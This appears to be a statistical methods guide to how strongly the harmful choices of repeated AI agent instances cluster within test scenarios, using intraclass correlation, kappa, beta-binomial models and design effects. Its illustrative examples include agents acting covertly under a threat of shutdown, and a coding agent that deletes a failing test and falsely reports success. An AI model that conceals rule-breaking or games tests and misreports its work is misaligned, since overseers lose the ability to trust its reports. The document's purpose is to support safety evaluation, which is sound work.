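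For the clustered model, the squared distances from the overall share of 0.2 are 0.64, 0.49, 0.01, and 0.04 for each of the other seven scenarios, which add up to 1.42. Multiplying this by T/(S − 1), or 10/9, gives an MSB of 1.578. Only two scenarios had mixed results, and each adds 0.09 to the sum within scenarios, which gives an MSW of 0.020. The estimated correlation is (1.578 − 0.020) / (1.578 + 9 × 0.020), or 0.89. If one instance of this model makes the harmful choice, the chance that another instance in the same scenario does too is 0.2 + 0.89 × 0.8, or 91%.

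The estimate can be checked by hand by counting pairs of runs from the same scenario. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so the ten scenarios contain 450. Both runs are harmful in 81 of them, 45 from the first scenario and 36 from the second. That is 18% of pairs, whereas unrelated choices would give 4%. Dividing the excess of 0.14 by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives 0.875. A formula by the statisticians Fleiss and Cuzick gives the same value. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* used it to test whether goats on one farm tend to share a genotype. The analysis of variance gives a slightly higher value, 0.89, because it divides by S − 1, while the pair count in effect divides by S.

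The even model's estimate is negative, although Var(pₛ) can never be negative. This happens when the scenarios' shares differ less than chance alone would normally make them. The lowest possible estimate is −1/(T − 1), here −0.11, which occurs when every scenario has the same number of harmful runs. An estimate of −0.08 means that the test detected no correlation, but the true correlation may not be exactly zero. Ten scenarios are too few for a narrow confidence interval around either model's estimate. The evaluator should still report the negative number, because replacing negative estimates with zero would make an average over many tests too high.

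Estimates that are often clearly negative suggest a fault in the test. For example, if the evaluator reuses the same ten random seeds in every scenario, the shared random draws can make the scenarios' counts similar. When no run is harmful, MSB and MSW are both 0, so the estimate is undefined.

Some software fits a *logistic model* to yes-or-no data instead. The model assumes that the log odds of the harmful choice, the logarithm of pₛ/(1 − pₛ), follow a bell curve across scenarios. The software then reports a correlation on this hidden scale, which should not be used in the formula for the next instance. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes records from British general practices, found that the hidden-scale correlations for clinical events were much larger than the ordinary ones. Suppose the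 log odds have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, which makes the harmful-choice rate about 1.4%. The logistic model gives a correlation of 0.55, but the correlation between two instances' actual choices is 0.13. After one harmful choice, the chance of another is about 14%, but using the hidden-scale correlation would give 56%.

### Why high agreement can mean little

It may seem simpler to report the agreement rate, the probability that two instances in the same scenario make the same choice. Two instances disagree in scenario s with probability 2pₛ(1 − pₛ). Averaged over the pool, this gives:

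agreement rate = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

When harmful choices are rare, nearly all pairs agree because neither instance did anything wrong, and the correlation hardly affects the total.

| Harmful-choice rate | Agreement if ρ = 0 | Agreement if ρ = 0.5 | Agreement if ρ = 1 | Chance that the second acts if the first did, at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
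| 10% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 100% | 55.0% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 50.1% |

The clustered model from the ten-scenario example makes the same choice in both runs of a pair 96% of the time, and so does a model that makes the harmful choice 2% of the time, independently in every run. If one run in a pair makes the harmful choice, the chance that the other does too is about 90% for the clustered model and 2% for the independent one.

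Some published measures of consistency have the same weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task of two agent benchmarks. For each task, they doubled the share of successful runs, subtracted 1 and squared the result. A task scores 1 if all its runs have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. The average over tasks, called *outcome consistency*, equals twice the agreement rate minus 1 when there are many runs per task. It compares the variance between runs of the same task with 0.25, the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, whereas the intraclass correlation uses p(1 − p). An agent that almost always succeeds or almost always fails therefore gets a high score whether or not its rare exceptions cluster on particular tasks.

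In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) computed this score for agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific models. They tested 432 configurations, which differed in the information given to the agent, its time limit and other settings, and ran each configuration five times per task. A run counted as a genuine attempt if its result was clearly better than a trivial answer. On a task about classifying DNA sequences, only 0.5% of completed runs failed this test, and outcome consistency was 0.986. Independent runs with the same failure rate would score about 0.984, so a score of 0.986 is no evidence that failures clustered in particular configurations.

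On a task about estimating the distance of galaxies, 53.8% of completed runs fell short and outcome consistency was 0.727. Independent runs would have scored no more than about 0.34, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between runs of the same configuration. The runs were correlated because agents that received a full recipe for the task never fell short, while the others did so in 66% to 92% of runs. Consistency was higher on the DNA task, but only the galaxy task shows strong evidence of correlated failure.

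### A model for more than two instances

The formula for the next instance needs only p and ρ. A question about three or more instances, such as how often all ten runs of a scenario will be harmful, depends on the full distribution of pₛ. A common choice is the *beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and its variance is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). Setting this variance equal to ρp(1 − p) gives:

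α + β = 1/ρ − 1, with α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

The number of harmful choices among T runs of one scenario then follows the *beta-binomial distribution*.

The correlation determines the shape of the curve. At a harmful-choice rate of 20%, a correlation below about 0.17 gives a single hump, so most scenarios have fairly similar rates. Between 0.17 and 0.44, the curve is highest at zero and falls steadily, so many scenarios are nearly safe and a few are dangerous. Above 0.44, the curve is high at both ends and low in the middle, so in most scenarios either almost no instances make the harmful choice or almost all do.

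For the clustered model, the formulas give α = 0.026 and β = 0.103. With these values, 75% of scenarios should have no harmful runs out of ten, 15% should have ten, and the remaining 10% should have mixed results. This matches the data reasonably well, where seven scenarios had no harmful runs, one had ten, and two were mixed. If every run had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, only 11% of scenarios would have no harmful runs, and about one in ten million would have ten.

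Under the beta-binomial model, if k of n runs in a scenario were harmful, the probability that the next one is harmful is (α + k)/(α + β + n). For example, if p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, then α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. The probability is 20% before any runs and 60% after one harmful run, which matches the simpler formula. It rises to 73% after two harmful runs in a row and 80% after three.

The beta distribution is an assumption that p and ρ alone can't confirm. A model that has a 60% chance of making the harmful choice in a third of scenarios and no chance in the rest also has p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. One harmful run again raises the probability that the next run is harmful to 60%, but further harmful runs don't raise it more, because the first already shows that the scenario is in the dangerous third. An evaluator who wants to predict how a large fleet will behave should therefore look at the number of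 harmful runs in each scenario as well as p and ρ.

### Correlations in published tests of agents

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation for agents that answer difficult questions. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA requires reasoning and tools such as web search, and FRAMES requires finding and combining facts from several documents. A language model judged whether each answer was correct. On FRAMES, eight agents had correlations from 0.50 to 0.74 (the abstract gives 0.71 as the upper end). On GAIA, the researchers tested two agents with web search on the full question set, which has three levels of difficulty.

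| GAIA level | GPT-4o: correct answers | GPT-4o: ρ | GPT-5: correct answers | GPT-5: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret these values with a scale from medical measurement. Reliability is good at 0.75 or above, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75, and poor below 0.50. A high value means an agent tends to get the same questions right every time, so a developer can trust the result of a single run and knows which questions need work. When developers replace one component of an agent system with a more accurate one, the researchers advise them to check that the correlation has risen too.

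For harmful choices, the same value means that failures tend to occur together. The correlation doesn't depend on which outcome the evaluator counts as 1, so it applies equally to correct and wrong answers. GPT-5's correlation of 0.774 on the easiest questions is "good" on the scale. It also means that when one run gets a question wrong, another run does so 86% of the time, although only 38% of all answers are wrong. If a model had the same correlation for harmful choices and made them in 10% of runs, then when one run made a harmful choice, another run in the same scenario would do so 80% of the time.

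Rabanser and colleagues also value consistency. They consider an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks far more manageable than one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Like the all-or-nothing model, the first agent is easier to repair but worse for a fleet whose instances all face the same task at once. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a consistent agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't share.

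GPT-4o's results on the hardest questions are another example of why agreement is a poor substitute for correlation. Its correlation of 0.304 counts as poor, yet two of its runs give the same result 91% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 on the easiest questions. GPT-4o's runs agree so often because nearly all of them are wrong.

Like the earlier studies of wrong answers, these figures don't indicate how strongly harmful choices are correlated.

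### Correcting for too few runs

Mustahsan and colleagues also recomputed the correlation with fewer runs per question. It was too high with few runs and fell as they added more, which they attributed to regression to the mean. They concluded that it settles after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA questions and about 32 on the hardest.

Much of the fall probably comes from their formula. To measure how much questions differ, they take the variance of the observed shares of correct answers and do not subtract the part due to chance. On average, that variance is too large by the variance within a question divided by T. The excess is greatest when there are few runs, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. Starting from the 64-run values, one can calculate what the uncorrected formula should give with fewer runs. For GPT-4o, the results are close to what Mustahsan and colleagues found:

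| Runs per question | Level 1, reported | Level 1, expected from the missing correction | Level 3, reported | Level 3, expected from the missing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.341 | 0.353 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.322 | 0.326 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.564 | 0.313 | 0.311 |

The match is weakest for two runs at level 3, which has only 26 questions. With 64 runs, the correction would lower the published values by less than 0.01, so the main results still hold. The correction matters a lot with few runs, because the uncorrected formula gives a correlation of about 1/(T + 1) for a model whose T runs per scenario are completely independent. An evaluator would report 0.33 for the steady model with two runs per scenario, and 0.17 with five.

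The estimator based on MSB and MSW includes the correction because it subtracts MSW. Wiedmann and colleagues used this version, which suits their design of five runs per configuration. In the agents' numerical scores, they found that differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance. Without the correction, the figure would have been about 46%. They also subtracted each task's average score before combining tasks. Otherwise, differences between tasks would have counted as differences between configurations, and the combined correlation would have been higher than the value for any single task.

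A reader who knows the number of runs per question, T, can correct a published value r. The corrected correlation is x/(1 + x), where x = r/(1 − r) − 1/T. Mustahsan and colleagues ran one agent, o4-mini deep research, only eight times per question because of its cost, and reported 0.621 for GAIA, which corrects to 0.60. For GPT-4o on the easiest questions, the correction lowers the two-run value from 0.648 to 0.57, close to the corrected 64-run value of 0.56.

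## Comparing choices among many options, texts and sequences of actions

An agent under pressure usually has more than two options. It might break a rule openly, break it and hide the violation, refuse, or ask a human. It also makes a series of tool calls and writes text about them. Two instances can agree in one of these respects and differ in another, so the measured agreement depends on which of them the evaluator compares.

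### Several options

Let qₖ be the probability that an instance chooses option k in a given scenario. Two instances that sample independently both choose option k with probability qₖ², so the probability that they pick the same option, whichever it is, is:

same-option probability = Σqₖ²

The probability that two randomly chosen instances pick the same option in a scenario is 1 if all instances agree and 1/K if they spread evenly over K options. The agreement rate is the average of this probability over scenarios. If nₖ of T runs chose option k, the evaluator can estimate the probability for that scenario by counting matching pairs of runs, as Σnₖ(nₖ − 1) / [T(T − 1)]. Summing the squared shares would overestimate it, because that would count each run as agreeing with itself.

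*Entropy*, −Σqₖ ln qₖ, measures how widely the choices are spread. It is 0 when all instances choose the same option. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common options that would be just as varied. Entropy gives more weight to rare options than the same-option probability does, which helps if the rare option is the dangerous one. But ten runs will miss an option with a 5% chance 60% of the time, so entropy tends to be too low when there are few runs, a bias the pair count does not have.

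Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times in each of five scenarios. "Comply" means the agent openly does the forbidden thing, and "act covertly" means the agent does it and conceals having done so.

| Scenario | Comply | Refuse | Ask a human | Act covertly | Same-option probability | Entropy | Equally common options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
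| Offer of more power | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Missing approval | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Threat of shutdown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Budget cut | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.37 | 3.9 |
| All runs | 11 | 20 | 8 | 11 | | | |

The agreement rate is the average of the same-option probabilities, 0.609. Some of that agreement would occur even if the scenario made no difference. If every run drew its option from the overall shares (22%, 40%, 16% and 22%), two runs would agree with probability 0.22² + 0.40² + 0.16² + 0.22² = 0.282. *Fleiss's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

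κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, κ is 0.455. With two options, κ equals the pair-count estimate of ρ. With more than two, it is a weighted average of the correlations for each option against all the others, which can differ a lot. Here they are 0.68 for acting covertly, 0.52 for complying, 0.41 for refusing and 0.17 for asking a human. If one instance acts covertly, there is a 75% chance that another instance in the same scenario will too, but the corresponding chance for asking a human is 31%. An evaluator who is worried about covert action should report the correlation for that option, because the overall κ understates how strongly covert actions cluster.

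*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The expected disagreement comes from pairs of different runs in the pooled data, which makes alpha slightly higher than kappa, at 0.466 in the example, though the gap shrinks as the number of runs grows. Alpha also works when some scenarios have fewer runs than others, and it can treat some disagreements as larger than others. In PropensityBench, for example, an instance that gives in at pressure level 3 behaves more like one that gives in at level 4 than one that holds out until level 12. Kappa counts both differences as complete disagreement, but alpha can weight each by the squared distance between the levels.

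### Low kappa when nearly all instances act alike

Suppose the agent is run ten times in each of ten scenarios, acts covertly in 96 of the 100 runs, and refuses once in each of four scenarios. Two runs of the same scenario agree 92.0% of the time, but two runs drawn from the whole set would agree 92.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore −0.04, even though a fleet of 1,000 instances would produce about 960 covert acts in any of these scenarios.

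Like ρ, kappa measures only how much the scenario affects the choice, so it does not reflect that this agent acts covertly in every scenario. A low kappa is reassuring only when the harmful options are also rare.

One alternative is to fix chance agreement at 1/K, as if all K options were equally likely. This gives Bennett's S, which is 0.89 in this example. For two options and many runs, S equals the outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues report. But S rises as the evaluator lists more options, even if the agents never choose the added ones. For the same 100 runs, S is 0.84 with two listed options and 0.91 with ten. Reporting each option's share and the agreement rate alongside kappa is safer.

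### Sequences of actions

Suppose three instances of the programming agent face the test that no correct program can pass. In run A, the agent runs the tests, reads a file, deletes the broken test and sends a report claiming success. In run B, the agent calls the same tools in the same order, but it deletes a temporary log instead of the test and admits in its report that the test cannot be passed. In run C, the agent reads a file and runs the tests, does both again, then deletes the broken test and sends a report claiming success.

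| Comparison | Runs A and B | Runs A and C |
|---|---|---|
| First tool called | Same | Different |
| Set of tools used | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of calls to each tool | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Order of tools | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| First irreversible action, with its target | Different | Same |

The first four comparisons follow *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026). The score for the set of tools is the number of tools that both runs used, divided by the number that either used. The score in the next row is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two runs' tool frequencies. The score for order comes from the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one list of calls into the other. Turning A into C takes two insertions, and the longer list has six calls, so the score is 1 − 2/6.

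None of these four scores rates A and C as more alike than A and B, although A and C did the harm, because the scores compare only tool names and not what the agent deleted. Comparing sets of tools also leaves out repetition, so deleting one file counts the same as deleting a thousand. The order score reflects repetition, but it also drops for harmless detours such as C's second round of testing. The first tool call often carries little information. In the customer-service tasks that Bouchard and Chauhan used, it was usually a message to the user.

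Comparing the first irreversible action and its target comes closer to measuring the harm. The evaluator lists in advance which actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a file without a backup or sending money, and records the first one in each run, or "none". The result is a choice among several options, so the evaluator can apply the same-option probability and kappa to it. However, this comparison leaves out everything that happens later, and it misses harm that builds up from small steps, as when an agent reads one private record after another.

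Studies of ordinary tasks show how much the measured similarity between runs depends on what is compared. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email. The order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, while the details that agents passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, had an average of 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a step as zero agreement on details if the two runs call different tools. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word. Rabanser and colleagues found that their agents repeated the same types of action from run to run more reliably than the order of those actions.

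Yagubyan considers the variation in details harmless because it had little relation to whether the agents completed their tasks. That is plausible when two runs only phrase a search differently, but under pressure the details can matter most, as in runs A and B. Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps and suggests monitoring only those steps. This could miss many harmful choices, since an agent may try several permitted actions before it breaks a rule.

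A language model can also read two full transcripts and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan checked such a judge against the final state of a database for 1,365 pairs of runs. It identified 93% of the pairs that had the same outcome, but 12% of the pairs it called equivalent had different outcomes. That error rate could hide a rare harmful act, so an evaluator should check the judge on pairs in which only one run did harm.

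Bouchard and Chauhan also tested whether agreement between runs predicts success. In one test with GPT-4o mini, they kept the conversation history fixed and sampled only the agent's next action. Agreement on that action predicted success only slightly better than guessing. Agreement between complete reruns predicted it better, apparently because later steps added information. Evaluators who sample continuations from a saved history should therefore run each one to its end.

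*Agent Behavior Maps*, a 2026 paper that compares agents by their behaviour, does not count two invalid first actions as agreement. Otherwise, two agents that both failed to produce a usable command would appear to have made the same decision.

### A clinical agent on identical inputs

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues tested whether agents that order medical tests, medicines and referrals give the same orders when the input is the same (*Same Patient, Different Order*, September 2026). They used 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated access to patient records, and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each model on each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for 1,000 runs in total. The table counts only tasks in which the agent issued an order in at least one run.

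| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |
| Some runs issued no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Runs sent orders to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Benchmark's pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

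At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied across the five runs of every task with an order. The number of tasks with any variation tends to rise with the number of runs. If an agent issues its usual order 90% of the time, five runs will contain a deviation 41% of the time and ten runs 65% of the time. The share of pairs of runs that differ does not tend to rise, so it can be compared with other studies. This share is 1 minus the agreement rate, which was only 22% for Llama.

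These figures depend on when two orders count as the same. The strictest comparison covers the whole request and its address on the record system. The address matters because, when the researchers sent an identical request to two addresses the agents had used, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The clinical comparison covers codes, doses and recorded values, but not timestamps or the label beside each code. One run wrote "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another "Orthopedic surgery referral" next to the same code. Counting such labels would have raised Llama's result at the lower temperature from 0 tasks to 10.

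In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed but the benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict. Across all four settings there were 38 such tasks, and in 36 of them every run failed.

Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that orders can differ between identical runs in ways that can't be seen from the score. They used small models, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card, and a leading model might show no such differences. The benchmark records orders without carrying them out. The 50 tasks come from only five families of similar tasks, and when the researchers resampled whole families, the uncertainty range in two of the four settings stretched from 0% to 100%. They write that "the protocol transfers; the rates do not." The agent never passed a task all five times while changing what it ordered, so the study does not show that successful agents are inconsistent. The study measured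 mistakes in routine work, with no pressure to do harm.

### Free text

Agents also produce reports, explanations and messages, which almost never match word for word. A common way to compare them is *embedding similarity*. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

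In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this measure to study how much language models repeat themselves. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to different requests had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues give only as a guide to the scale.

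Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same average similarity within models, 0.805, but questioned its meaning. They compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Models still seem to repeat some ideas, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether people would repeat themselves less.

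The weakness of embedding similarity is more serious for decisions. "I deleted the failing test and all remaining tests pass" and "I kept the failing test and all remaining tests pass" share nearly all their words but describe opposite choices. Two agents that both deleted the test may also report it very differently, one with "Done" and the other with a page of explanation. Any of these reports may be false, so the evaluator has to compare them with the log.

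Changes in wording can also increase measured variety without changing the ideas much. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, an embedding-based measure of variety rose from 44 to 120. The number of equally common ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. That rise could be chance, although the labelling model also failed to classify more of the answers. Similar answers are also weak evidence of shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, the similarity in meaning between different models' answers had no clear relation to how often the models failed together.

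It is usually better to label what each text asserts or decides, and then treat the labels as options. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 answers that gave metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The variety was equivalent to 6.2 equally common metaphors, but some answers offered several. Among the 617 answers that committed to one, the variety was equivalent to only 1.9. An agent's message can likewise list options the agent does not take, so the evaluator should label the option the agent chose.

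The Hivemind results are evidence that copies of a model often write similar text. They do not show that the copies would make the same harmful choice, since none of the requests involved choosing between a permitted and a forbidden act.

### Choosing what to compare

An evaluator should measure agreement at the level at which the harm occurs. Suppose every instance of a purchasing agent responds to a budget cut by cancelling a contract it was supposed to keep, and each picks one of 100 suppliers at random. Any two instances agree 100% of the time on whether to cancel, but on average only 1% of the time on which supplier to drop. The first figure matters if any cancellation harms the agent's own customer, while the second matters if the main danger is that a supplier goes bankrupt when many customers leave at once.

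| Where the harm occurs | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the rule does damage | Whether each instance broke it, using ρ |
| Different responses need different remedies | The option chosen, with a separate correlation for each harmful option |
| Many instances hit the same target | The act together with its target |
| A step is dangerous only before another, such as deleting data before backing it up | Whether the steps occurred in the dangerous order |
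| Many readers receive the same false claim | The claim that each text makes |

Some acts do harm at more than one level. For example, the purchasing agents could hurt their own customers and also bankrupt a supplier. The evaluator can calculate both figures from the same runs if the log records each action's target as well as the tool's name.

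## How many scenarios and runs are enough

An evaluator who runs 100 scenarios 50 times each has 5,000 results. If ρ is high, most of them repeat the result of the first run of the same scenario. The estimate of the harmful-choice rate, p, is then much less precise than an estimate from 5,000 independent runs.

### What repeated runs add

Suppose an evaluator counts the harmful choices among the T runs of one scenario. Each choice has variance p(1 − p), so if the choices were independent, the count would have variance Tp(1 − p). But runs of the same scenario also vary together. There are T(T − 1) ordered pairs of different runs, and each pair adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the count is therefore:

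Tp(1 − p) × [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. If the evaluator draws S scenarios independently, the same factor applies to the variance of the overall rate. Dividing the total number of runs by it gives the effective number of runs:

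effective number = ST / [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for 50 runs per scenario is 25.5, so the 5,000 runs give an estimate of p only as precise as 196 independent runs would. The confidence interval for p is about five times as wide as it would be if all 5,000 runs were independent, because its width grows with the square root of the design effect. Running each scenario more often would hardly help, since the effective number of runs can never exceed S/ρ, which is 200 here.

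Measured correlations between repeated outputs are often this high. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median correlation was 0.74, and intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been. In simulations, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true rate only 60% to 72% of the time.

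Evaluators need this correction when they want to generalise to other scenarios from the same pool, as a risk assessment usually must. If only the tested scenarios matter, differences between them are not a source of error, and Zhou and colleagues found that the intervals based on independent runs were then about twice as wide as necessary.

### When no run is harmful

Suppose none of the 5,000 runs produces a harmful choice. If the runs were independent and each had probability p of producing one, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^5000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/5000, or 0.06%. More generally, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after n independent runs with no events. For correlated runs, a simple approximation replaces n with the effective number of runs.

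| ρ | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on p, rule of three | Upper bound on p, beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 847 | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% | 0.67% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns that using an effective number in a formula for independent runs is only a heuristic, and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. At a correlation of 0.5, that model lowers the bound from 1.5% to 0.67%, because the beta distribution spreads the risk over many scenarios, including some where harmful choices are unlikely in any one run but would probably show up at least once in 50.

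The lower bound depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the model has a 50% chance of making the harmful choice in 3% of scenarios and never makes it in the others. The correlation is again about 0.5 and p is 1.5%, but a draw of 100 scenarios has a 5% chance of missing every dangerous one. An evaluator who doesn't know how the risk is distributed should therefore use the 1.5% bound.

The evaluator also can't tell from this test which row of the table applies, because without any harmful choices, any value of ρ fits the data if p is low enough. The evaluator could use a value measured under stronger pressure, but only by assuming that ρ is the same under weaker pressure. The only bound that holds for every ρ is 3%, and the evaluator could have got it by running each scenario once. For example, a model that always makes the harmful choice in 1% of scenarios, and never in the rest,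 has a 37% chance of passing all 100 scenarios, however often the evaluator repeats them.

Published safety results rarely give enough detail for this calculation. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 20 responses to those four prompts were harmful. The rate per response could therefore be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, and readers cannot calculate ρ. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found none that reported how strongly repeated responses depended on one another.

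### Dividing a fixed budget

For a fixed total number of runs, the design effect is smallest when each scenario is run once. *CyclicJudge* (2026) likewise concludes that the budget for a language-model benchmark should go to new scenarios until there are none left, and only then to repeats. But an evaluator who also wants to estimate ρ needs at least two runs per scenario, and so has to accept a larger design effect.

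The next table shows what 1,000 runs can achieve if p is 10%, ρ is 0.5 and the scenario probabilities follow a beta distribution. The margins are large-sample approximations, which are least reliable in the last row.

| Scenarios × runs | 95% margin for p (percentage points) | 95% margin for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | ±1.9 | Cannot be estimated |
| 500 × 2 | ±2.3 | ±0.13 |
| 200 × 5 | ±3.2 | ±0.12 |
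| 100 × 10 | ±4.4 | ±0.15 |
| 20 × 50 | ±9.4 | ±0.29 |

In this example, 500 scenarios with two runs each measure ρ almost as precisely as 200 with five, and measure p better. With only 20 scenarios, both estimates are much worse. Zhou and colleagues also found that a few runs were enough. When they estimated the correlation from half their problems and compared it with the correlation on the other half, the average error was 0.10 to 0.11 with two runs per problem and 0.08 with five. Mustahsan and colleagues recommended more runs, but these were probably needed mainly because their formula lacked the correction for chance.

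Writing a good scenario can cost far more than running it, which is a reason for more repeats. If a new scenario costs C times as much as one run, the formula that Zhou and colleagues use implies that p is most precise when:

T = √[C(1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is about 30 when ρ is 0.1, 10 when it is 0.5, and 3 when it is 0.9. The evaluator will not know ρ beforehand but can roughly estimate it from a pilot with two or three runs per scenario.

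The evaluator also needs more runs when pₛ, the probability of the harmful choice in a particular scenario, is close to 0 or 1. If pₛ is 2%, two runs will both be harmless 96% of the time, and it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful choice. If pₛ is 98%, it takes just as many to see a refusal. Mistaking 2% for zero has little effect on the estimate of ρ, but 1,000 instances in that scenario would make about 20 harmful choices.

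### Intervals from resampling whole scenarios

The *bootstrap* is a practical way to get intervals for p and ρ. The evaluator draws S scenarios at random from the S tested ones, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each scenario together, then recalculates both estimates. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results for each estimate as its interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples repeated answers this way because treating them as independent understates the error.

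Suppose an evaluator runs 20 scenarios ten times each. No runs are harmful in 16 of the scenarios, five are harmful in each of two others, and all ten are harmful in each of the remaining two. The estimates are 15% for p and 0.79 for ρ. Resampling scenarios gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 30% for p, whereas treating the 200 runs as independent would give about 10% to 20%. The interval for ρ is 0.41 to 1. If p is 15%, then after one instance makes the harmful choice, the chance that the next instance in the same scenario also makes it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

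The interval is wide because only four scenarios contain any harmful choices. About 12% of resamples leave out both scenarios where every run was harmful, which brings the estimate of ρ below 0.5. Another 12% or so leave out both scenarios where only some runs were harmful, and nearly all of these give an estimate of exactly 1.

The measurements by Zhou and colleagues suggest similar uncertainty. With 99 problems, the interval for ρ was 0.68 to 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 to 0.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so with 20 problems the intervals would be about 0.40 and 0.76 wide. Gemini's is wider partly because it failed in only 13% of runs, so fewer problems provide evidence of whether its failures cluster.

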